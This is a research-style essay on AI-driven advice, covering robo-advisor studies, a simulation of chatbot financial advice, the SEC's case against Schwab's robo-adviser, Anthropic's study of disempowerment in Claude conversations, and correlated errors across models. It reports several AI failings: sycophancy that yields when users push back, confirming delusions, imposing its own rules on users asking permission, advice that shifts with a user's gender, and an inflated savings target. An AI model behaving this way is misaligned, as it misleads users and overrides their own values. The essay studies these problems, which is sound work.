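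Finance is a favourable test for the welfarist case because cautious and adventurous investors can both benefit from a portfolio with a higher Sharpe ratio. Each can combine it with more or less of a safe asset to get the risk they want. A robo-advisor can therefore improve a client's investments without knowing much about what she wants from life. US investment advisers also have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, which providers of general-purpose assistants usually don't.

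### Who gained

Rossi and Utkus studied more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments before joining Vanguard's service between 2015 and 2017. The median client had a portfolio of $407,652. The table shows how the average portfolio changed. Some rows overlap because an index fund can hold shares or bonds.

| Share of portfolio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
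| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |

Sharpe ratios rose by 16%, because risk fell by about as much while expected returns fell only slightly. The biggest gains went to people who had held few shares, few index funds and few foreign investments. Clients also spent about six fewer hours a year on their investments, a time saving that Rossi and Utkus value at $450.

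The funds' own charges fell from 0.23% to 0.10% a year on average, but the service adds a fee of up to 0.30%. With the maximum fee, someone with the median portfolio would pay about $1,630 a year instead of about $940, in return for a better portfolio and more free time.

Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because clients chose when to join and might have changed their investments anyway. But an algorithm that clients hadn't seen made the changes, so the clients' own plans are unlikely to explain most of them. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

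D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied the Indian tool, which leaves more decisions to the client. The tool uses three years of daily prices to calculate how much of each stock she should hold, and can include as many as 15 other stocks that the brokerage has selected. She can then place all the trades with one click.

Clients who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number on average, and their portfolios became less volatile and did better relative to the market. Clients who had held more than ten stocks ended up holding fewer. They also traded more and paid more in fees, without earning better returns.

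So the tool helped people who were making a mistake and cost some of the others money, much as warning labels can put off people who already drink the right amount. But here the two groups are easy to tell apart, because owning a single stock is usually a mistake for anyone who wants a good return without unnecessary risk, and the account shows how many stocks a client owns. D'Acunto and colleagues recommend that firms aim such tools at people with undiversified portfolios.

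Some biases also shrank. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. It is measured as the gap between the share of winners sold and the share of losers sold. If someone sells 5 of her 20 winners (25%) and 4 of her 20 losers (20%), the gap is 5 percentage points. Among the tool's users, the average gap was about 2 points beforehand and about 30% smaller afterwards. Users also became less inclined to sell their best performers ahead of middling stocks. Trend chasing, or buying stocks that have just gone up, fell by only about 1%.

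People may have learned to trade better, or the tool's trades may have been less biased. The data cover too short a period to show which, and the median user tried the tool only once.

To check whether the tool caused these changes, D'Acunto and colleagues used records of phone calls. The brokerage had asked its human advisers to call clients and promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients advisers tried but failed to reach the same day. The biases shrank in this comparison too, but the reduction in volatility disappeared. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the second includes people who would have refused to try the tool.

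### People who could not join before

Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo advisors and access to wealth management*, studied what happened when Wealthfront, a fully automated service, cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500 in 2015. The share of its clients from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution, with wealth of roughly $1,000 to $42,000, more than doubled. Before the change, most new clients from this group had invested exactly $5,000, which suggests that the minimum had kept others from joining. The poorest fifth did not join in greater numbers.

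Using an economic model, Reher and Sokolinski estimated that the change was worth as much to new clients as consuming 0.8% more over their lifetimes. For people over 55 it was worth 1.7%, because they had less time left to earn enough to meet the old minimum. The gain would have been 70% smaller without better diversification. Unlike most retirement funds, Wealthfront adjusted portfolios to clients' wealth as well as their age, and the two adjustments contributed equally to the gain. Personal information therefore had some value, but much of it came from two or three facts.

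These results weaken the case for steering investors who haven't asked for help. In the Vanguard study, the people who stood to gain most were the most likely to sign up and the least likely to quit. At Wealthfront, many people with modest savings joined once they could afford to. A paternalist would be more interested in those who never join. Reher and Sokolinski cite evidence that investors with certain biases choose financial apps that feed those biases, so these investors might avoid a robo-advisor because its portfolios are sensible. None of the three studies tested enrolling such people anyway.

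### Are human advisers any better?

The clients in the Indian study already had human advisers, yet some owned only one or two stocks. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The advisers may have shared their clients' biases, or they may have told clients what they wanted to hear. Or the advisers may have recommended diversifying, but the clients lost patience with discussing and approving each trade.

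There is evidence that advisers share their clients' biases. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, whom D'Acunto and colleagues cite, found that advisers follow their own poor advice when they invest their own money. Such advisers aren't cheating anyone, and a duty of loyalty would not improve their advice because they already believe in it. Other advisers have conflicts of interest, and Reher and Sokolinski cite studies in which commissions led advisers to recommend inferior products.

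An algorithm has no bad habits of its own in this sense, but it can repeat its designers' mistakes for every client at once. The Indian tool, for example, estimated risk from only three years of prices, and D'Acunto and colleagues think it probably put too much money into stocks that had recently risen sharply.

Robo-advisors also have the advantage of carrying out their own advice. Rossi and Utkus consider this crucial, and cite a German study in which very few households followed the unbiased advice they were offered. But Vanguard's clients had also discussed the plan with a person first, and no study here randomly assigned similar clients to a robo-advisor or a human, so we can't tell from this evidence which makes fewer mistakes.

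### A lifetime of chatbot advice

General-purpose chatbots can discuss spending and saving as well as investments. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied where this advice would lead. They asked 1,000 US adults to write messages to a chatbot describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest, and kept 952 of the responses.

They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, using realistic figures for wages, job losses, taxes and investment returns. For each simulated year, they took the messages from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status and changed the figures to match the simulated person's. They sent the messages to GPT-5.2 and used a smaller model to turn its advice into dollar amounts. In one example, the advice to a 26-year-old earning $68,810 with $24,380 in savings came to spending $44,378 over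 the year and saving $17,845. The simulated person followed the advice, the simulation drew the year's investment returns and any job loss, and the process repeated for the next year.

The advice was better than what respondents did on their own. A third of them owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had under $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 by age 30. The proportion they held in shares declined after about age 45, as standard theory recommends. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

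The chatbot handled changes in people's circumstances less well. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, it advised them to cut their spending by about as much, even if they had enough savings to cover the gap. In the researchers' economic model, spending hardly falls, because the savings are there to cover a bad year. The chatbot also rarely told people to rebalance, which a robo-advisor does automatically. Its advice often used round numbers, and the same request could produce quite different answers. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the recommended proportion in shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

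Giving GPT-5.2 each person's age, income, savings and current investments made almost no difference to its advice after a job loss. The advice improved with a longer prompt written by the researchers, which also set out assumptions about returns, taxes and benefits, and told the model to act as a professional trained in lifetime planning. As with OpenAI's sample savings plan, facts about a user's finances were not enough to ensure good advice. Most users won't write the longer prompt themselves. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told Vereckey in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*.

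The chatbot also told people to save more than standard theory can easily explain. The economic model matches its advice only if people are assumed to care 3.4% more about their well-being next year than this year. At that rate, well-being 30 years from now would count about 2.7 times as much as well-being now. Economists normally assume that people care somewhat less about the future.

Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that this could be a form of paternalism, in which the model recommends a high target to make up for people's tendency to fall short. Suppose someone should save 12% of her pay but usually saves only three-quarters of what she plans. Telling her to aim for 16% would get her to 12%. But a more disciplined user who got the same advice would save 4 percentage points too much, and neither user asked for an inflated figure. The study doesn't show that this is why the model recommended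 so much saving. The model may just have been repeating the cautious advice common in personal finance writing.

### Different advice for different people

Choukhmane and colleagues also ran the simulation with messages from only one group of respondents at a time. The simulated people were otherwise the same and had the same luck, so any difference in their wealth came from how the messages were written and how the model responded.

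| Messages written by | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got a financial literacy question wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less in shares |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Less saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less in shares |

To find out why women got different advice, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The model recommended 1.50 percentage points less in diversified shares for messages written by women and labelled female than for messages written by men and labelled male. About two-thirds of this gap came from what women wrote and one-third from the label. This split applies to the advice in a single year, not to the $60,000 difference in wealth.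 Labels for race made no measurable difference.

The gender gap is small compared with the variation between answers to the same request. But random variation tends to average out over 40 years of advice, while a consistent gap adds up.

Women may on average want less risk than men, so some of the difference could be reasonable. But one woman's wishes can differ from the average, and an assistant that changes its advice because of her gender relies on the kind of general presumption that Mill distrusted. It would do better to ask her how much risk she wants. The two-thirds that comes from people's own messages is harder to assess. Women mentioned debt and safe investments more often, for example, and a good human adviser would try to find out whether this reflected what they wanted, what they needed, or what they had learned about investing.

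The simulation shows what would happen if people followed the advice every year, which few would do. Choukhmane and colleagues mention early evidence from Moss and colleagues (2026), who used data from an AI investment adviser. Its clients acted on its recommendations, but those who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took. These clients may have been worse investors to begin with, and might have done worse still without the AI, so the result doesn't show that giving clients less control would help them.

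### Schwab's hidden cash

Robo-advisors can also benefit the firms that run them at clients' expense. In June 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab with misleading clients of their robo-advisor, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios.

According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory or hidden fees. Between 2015 and 2018, it told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of their money it kept in cash, but its own analyses showed that under most market conditions, the cash would leave them with less money for the same amount of risk. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid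 clients.

The SEC's announcement gives no total for clients' losses. Suppose a client has $50,000 with the service, 10% of it in cash, and would have earned 3 percentage points more on that cash elsewhere. She loses $150 a year without ever being billed for it. That is 0.3% of her account, as much as Vanguard's standard advisory fee.

Schwab's subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, but agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid gains and interest. They also agreed to have an independent consultant review what they told clients about the service.

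The case was about what Schwab hid. Keeping cash for the firm's benefit is not in itself illegal if clients know about it. *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* told investors that it was important to understand the role of cash and how Schwab earned income from it. Someone who reads this can choose another service, but many people use a robo-advisor to avoid studying such things.

The cash allocation was not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because its purpose was to make money for Schwab. But clients couldn't easily have known that. Holding some cash can be prudent, so a client might well have assumed that it was there for her protection. Vanguard's service, by contrast, cut its clients' average cash holding from 19% to 2%. A chatbot that steered users towards an inferior fund for its provider's benefit could present the recommendation as good advice, so the motive could be as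 hard to recognise as Schwab's.

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that dealt with such conflicts more directly. It aimed to stop brokers and investment advisers from using predictive analytics, AI and similar technologies to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investor, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). An industry group quoted in 401k Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* objected that the requirements were too broad and could discourage innovation.

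The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), any future regulation in this area would start with a new proposal. The antifraud law used against Schwab still applies. But Schwab was punished under that law years after it misled its clients, while the proposed rule was meant to prevent the harm. The rule would have covered only brokers and investment advisers, so it might not have applied to a company whose general-purpose assistant gives financial advice.

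### Where the agreed measure runs out

Automated investing is probably the best evidence so far that software can correct people's mistakes at a reasonable cost. It helped people most when they had been investing poorly. But it needed little of the detailed personal knowledge that is supposed to revive the case for paternalism. Vanguard sorted its clients into five groups, and much of the benefit came from advice that suits almost everyone, such as spreading money across many investments. A government or employer could do some of this with a well-designed default.

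Almost everybody would take a higher return for the same risk, but people agree much less about how much they should save, since that depends on how much the future should count. Choukhmane and colleagues' finding that the chatbot gave the future unusual weight is therefore partly about values, and more data on returns could not show that this weight was wrong.

The woman who is saving for a car could safely let a robo-advisor decide where to keep the deposit. If it chose badly, she could compare the result with what a savings account would have paid. But if an assistant gave her bad advice about whether to skip dinner with her sister to reach the deposit sooner, or steered that decision for its provider's benefit, no regulator could calculate what she had lost.

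## Conversation records and surveys on how far people defer to AI

Some people already ask an AI whether to leave a job or skip a family dinner. Anthropic and OpenAI keep records of such conversations and have published analyses of them. The records cover far more people than any trial, and those people were using AI for their own reasons. The records are therefore a better guide than trials to how often people let an AI decide for them, but they rarely show what happened next.

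### How often people ask what to do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a million conversations from March and April, narrowed down to about 639,000 from different users. An automated classifier identified about 6% of these users as wanting to know what they themselves should do (e.g. "Should I…?"). Of these, 27% asked about health, 26% about their careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. An earlier Anthropic study classed 2.9% of conversations as "affective", but it used a different definition, so the two figures don't show that guidance-seeking has doubled.

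ChatGPT users probably ask for guidance more often than Claude users, since Fortune (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT mainly for personal purposes and Claude mainly for work. Marketplace (2025) reports that in OpenAI's 2025 usage study, the most common use was "practical guidance", and 70% of conversations were about people's private lives. But practical guidance includes workout routines and grocery lists, so it is a much broader category than Anthropic's.

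Many of these people may have nobody else to ask at the time. OpenAI found that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Some users in Anthropic's study said they turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. A welfarist should compare the AI's advice with what these people would otherwise have had, which may be no advice.

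People can also ask AI for help and still make the decision themselves. Anthropic (2026) let outside research groups study Claude conversations from April and May. A Stanford group found that in over half of them, people delegated a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced.

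### The disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An assistant that writes a user's message to her sister creates that potential, but the user is disempowered only if the message doesn't express what matters to her.

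A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each from "none" to "severe". For actions, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, regularly delegating significant decisions as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life as severe. Finally, a model grouped similar conversations and summarised each group so the researchers could study them without reading people's messages.

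The table shows the results. The 1 in 6,000 figure comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the other figures come from Sharma and colleagues.

| What the AI may distort | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
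| Actions | The user hands over decisions across her life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate cases were more common, and counting them brings the share of conversations with the potential to distort the user's actions to nearly 0.9%. The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health. For software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%.

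Disempowerment potential was also higher among users who seemed vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis or isolation. A paternalist would most want to help these people, but they may also be the least able to notice when the help is bad.

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately. Some said afterwards, "It wasn't me." But most of those who acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported went on believing them. A provider that used regret to measure harm would therefore miss harmful false beliefs that users still held, such as conspiracy theories.

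### Asking permission

In one group of conversations especially close to the spending example, users asked Claude "is this okay" or "am I doing the right thing" about personal choices such as spending, dating and gaming. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do, often without asking what they cared about. Users frequently adopted its rules as their own.

This pattern can't have been very common, because only about 0.5% of conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements of any kind. But in more extreme versions, some people checked with Claude before eating or taking medicine, and one summary includes the question "should I shower or eat first".

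None of this is paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because the users asked. But a user who asks "is it okay if I eat out tonight?" hasn't said what would make it okay. The assistant applies her standard if it replies that she has $90 left in the dining budget she set, but applies its own if it replies that she should cook more, and she may not notice the difference.

Sharma and colleagues would prefer an assistant that helps users work out their own values. In one of their tests, when a user defers to the assistant, it counts as avoiding disempowerment if it refuses, turns the question back to the user's values, or asks for the user's consent. The first two can be paternalistic. Suppose a tired user says "just pick a restaurant", and the assistant withholds a choice and asks what she values in an evening out, because it thinks deciding for herself would be good for her. The assistant could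 avoid this problem by asking whether she'd like to talk it through, since she can say no.

### Users' ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs also got a higher share, but those in which users had acted against their values got a lower one.

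These ratings don't prove that people like being disempowered. Someone may give a thumbs up because Claude wrote a good message to her landlord, and nobody knows how she would have rated a version that left more to her. But the result is a problem for a provider that uses approval to judge whether its steering helps. The researchers also tested a model of the kind developers use to score responses during training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, choosing the responses the model scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.

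Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the increase was gradual, so the releases alone can't explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes, people may have stopped sending feedback about them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

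Newer models may be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to excessive agreement and flattery. Anthropic's guidance study found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial relationship problems, and the new model was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Other changes between the two models may have contributed to the drop.

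### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people whose conversations no provider has published. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey can't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people sought it out. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not replaced friends altogether for most of them.

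In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many had received professional counselling.

Figures for adults depend on what counts as relying on AI. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. But that figure includes people who have used AI to amuse themselves as well as those who ask it for advice on life choices.

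### Whether people accept being steered

People who like asking an AI for advice may still object if it corrects them unasked. Surveys of general attitudes toward AI don't measure this. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, but someone optimistic about AI may still not want it to block her restaurant booking.

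The conversation records contain some indirect evidence. An Oxford group in Anthropic's outside research programme found that people tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, but this doesn't show which came first. In the guidance study, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. An assistant that gives way like this would be a poor paternalist, because it would correct people only if they didn't mind.

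The records also include warnings that users hadn't asked for. Some people kept asking for reassurance about their health or relationships, and Claude often pointed this out. Many agreed but kept asking. Others were suicidal and refused to call a crisis line, sometimes angrily telling Claude to stop suggesting it. Sharma and colleagues think safety should come before empowerment in such emergencies, so even they accept some paternalism. These cases may make warnings look less effective than they are, because a person who heeded a warning and closed the app would not be in either group.

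None of this shows whether people would accept the same treatment more readily from a human. Ho argued that being stopped by a robot could be more frustrating than being stopped by a passer-by. A survey could test this by describing one act, such as delaying a payment for a day, and varying whether respondents are told that a bank clerk, a sister or an AI assistant did it. Respondents should also answer again after experiencing such a delay, since it is easy to approve of one in the abstract.

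### Harmful deference or sensible delegation

The disempowerment study can't show whether the users who handed over their decisions were worse off. A woman who asks Claude what to say in every email to her ex-husband may be losing her ability to deal with him, but she may also have found that the emails no longer lead to shouting. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring isn't harmful in itself, but their classifier rates conversations without any information about how things turned out.

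The classifier also makes mistakes. The researchers compared its ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, scoring each for seven features. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that conversations about relationships carry more risk than those about coding, but less reassuring for the rarest categories. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of those severe ratings would be false alarms, and a check on 50 conversations couldn't rule that out. The first screening step also missed about 12% of moderate or severe cases in a separate test.

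The study also lacks a human baseline. People ask their friends whether an ex was a narcissist too, and those friends have often heard only one side. The study covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but nobody has rated a comparable set of conversations between friends, so it can't show whether Claude is a riskier adviser than a friend.

### Comparing the records with the trials

In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about three-quarters of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, while severe deference is rare in the conversation records. These results are compatible because someone who follows a suggestion to go to bed earlier hasn't given up her own judgement. Most people in the trial also had only one 20-minute conversation, which is too short for the dependence found in conversations with hundreds of messages.

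The two kinds of evidence differ more on harm. The trial found little sign of it, whereas the records include people who damaged relationships or lost money after acting on what Claude had said. But the trial could easily have missed harm this rare. If signs of distorted action appeared in 1 in 5,600 conversations, we would expect fewer than one case in a trial with 2,302 people. Even at 20 times that rate, to allow for the personal topics, we would expect only about eight. The trial also used a second model to block harmful replies. However, some of the people in the records might have sent an equally regrettable message without Claude's help, and only a trial could show how many.

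On approval, the records agree with the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues: the conversations people like best aren't always good for them.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values might be less likely to distort them. That is close to the claim that better-informed AI makes a safer paternalist, but their study couldn't test it because it looked at each conversation separately. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. It could test the idea by also randomly varying whether Claude knew their values and asking them months later whether they stood by what they had done.

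## Shared models, similar advice and correlated mistakes

An assistant that gives bad advice about an ex-husband may mislead everyone who asks it a similar question that month, while a friend who gives the same advice misleads one person. Trials and conversation records mostly track users one at a time, so they can't show whether it matters that millions of people share an adviser.

Researchers call such sharing algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all grow the same crop and can lose it to one disease. The worry is correlated error, where many users or models make the same mistake because they share a source.

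### When everyone is wrong at once

Suppose a million people ask whether to retrain for a new job, and each has a 5% chance of getting bad advice. If each person asks a different friend and the friends' errors are independent, about 50,000 people will get bad advice. The standard deviation is

√(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 218,

so the number will usually be within a few hundred of 50,000. If they all ask one model that gives everybody the same answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all million do. The average is still 50,000.

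Real assistants fall somewhere in between, but even a small correlation greatly increases the standard deviation. If the errors of any two users have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation is √(1 + 999,999*ρ*) times what it would be with independent errors. When *ρ* is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 21,800, a hundred times as large.

A welfarist who just adds up each person's losses has no reason to mind this, because the expected total is the same. Correlation matters when one person's mistake does more harm because others have made it too. Suppose the bad advice is to train as a particular kind of technician, and each person who follows it lowers the yearly pay of all the others by one cent. With 50,000 extra technicians, each loses about $500 a year, or $25 million in total. With a million, each loses about $10,000, or $10 billion in total. A 5% chance of losing $10 billion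 is an expected loss of $500 million, 20 times the loss from independent errors. Something similar can happen when many people buy the same asset and later try to sell it at the same time.

Shared mistakes also leave people with nobody to learn from. If errors are independent, the chance that a person who got bad advice has five neighbours who all got bad advice too is about 1 in 3 million, so at least one neighbour will probably offer a different opinion. If all six used the same model, they may only confirm each other's mistake.

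A shared mistake has the advantage that a single correction can reach everyone. The correction helps much less if people have already sold their homes than if they have followed a poor monthly budget.

### A better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

So far the shared adviser has been no more accurate than the friends. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate ranked highest by either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both.

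In a simplified example, one of three candidates is worth $100,000 more to a firm than either of the others. A firm's own evaluator has a 50% chance of ranking her first and otherwise ranks her last. The algorithm has a 70% chance of ranking her first. The table shows how much a firm can expect to gain.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $37,500 | $32,500 |
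| Firm uses the algorithm | $52,500 | $35,000 |

Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each expects $35,000, which is less than the $37,500 each would expect if both used their own evaluators. This is because two independent evaluators have a 75% chance that at least one spots the outstanding candidate, while two copies of the algorithm make the same judgment and so have only a 70% chance.

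Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap, provided two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

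The calculated losses from sharing an algorithm are often small. In one case with two firms and three candidates, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less in total when both use the same algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the loss has an upper limit in a more general version of the model, and concludes that monoculture does not seem a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results improve greatly when firms take account of their rivals instead of all interviewing the top scorers.

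People who take advice can fall into the trap if they are competing for something, such as flats or school places. If one user's assistant overlooks a good flat, everyone else's may overlook it too. Firms have a reason to look where their rivals don't, but a flat-hunter usually can't know what other people's assistants have told them. Much personal advice, however, involves no competition. A better budget for the woman who is saving for a car doesn't make her neighbour's budget worse.

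In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject several common objections to monoculture but take the loss of exploration more seriously. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it, and nobody finds out that she was good. An assistant could likewise stop recommending a good restaurant after one bad month, and nobody would find out that it was good.

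The remedy would be to send some diners there anyway. But an assistant that steers a user to a less promising restaurant so that others can learn from her experience isn't acting for her good. That isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition, and the welfarist case for paternalism can't justify it.

### How often models make the same mistake

Users can choose between several assistants, which would help if the assistants made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

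Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even across companies. Someone who checks one leading assistant's advice with another may therefore get a less independent second opinion than she thinks.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs, then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job and competent recruiters working independently would also reject them.

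*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this point more generally. Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time. If all questions were equally hard and the models erred independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of questions. But suppose both models always answer the easier half of the questions correctly, and on the harder half each has an independent 50% chance of being right. They would then match on 75% of questions without sharing any blind spots.

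When Jo and colleagues allowed for how hard each question was, the excess agreement in Kim and colleagues' data shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so he was partly revising his own result.

However, adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real monoculture. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed barely correlated until models from other companies were added. In the larger data set, models also clustered by developer and family, which difficulty didn't explain.

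When models fail together, many users can be wrong at once, whatever the cause. If a question about pensions is hard for every model, for example, users of every model may get it wrong in the same week. But the cause matters for the remedy, because a second model can catch mistakes peculiar to the first but not a mistake that nearly all models make.

Forecasts of real events give a similar result with a similar problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that level, averaging all three forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would.

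But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is either 1 or 0. When something happens that hardly anyone could have foreseen, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they share no sources. Part of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from outcomes that surprised everyone. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions.

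### Similar values in everyday advice

Unlike a multiple-choice question, the question of whether to move to the city usually has no right answer. If models share an outlook on such questions, nobody can mark it wrong, but it could still push many people in the same direction.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries which of several replies to everyday requests they preferred. Some replies leaned towards religion and tradition, others towards secular reasoning; some put security first, others self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and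 would find comfort in her faith may get a secular reply from all 21. The pattern was weaker in some other languages, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

In *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to choose between two options in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums on careers, friendship and relationships. GPT-4o had labelled each option with its main value, such as fulfilment for moving to the city and stability for staying in a small town. All three models preferred options based on exploration and growth to those based on care and connection, which they chose least often.

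The study didn't record what the people with the dilemmas chose, or what their friends would have told them. People may mostly post on Reddit about friendships that are already going badly, in which case choosing growth over connection could often be right. The models also had to choose without asking questions or explaining their choices, which is not how people usually get advice from them.

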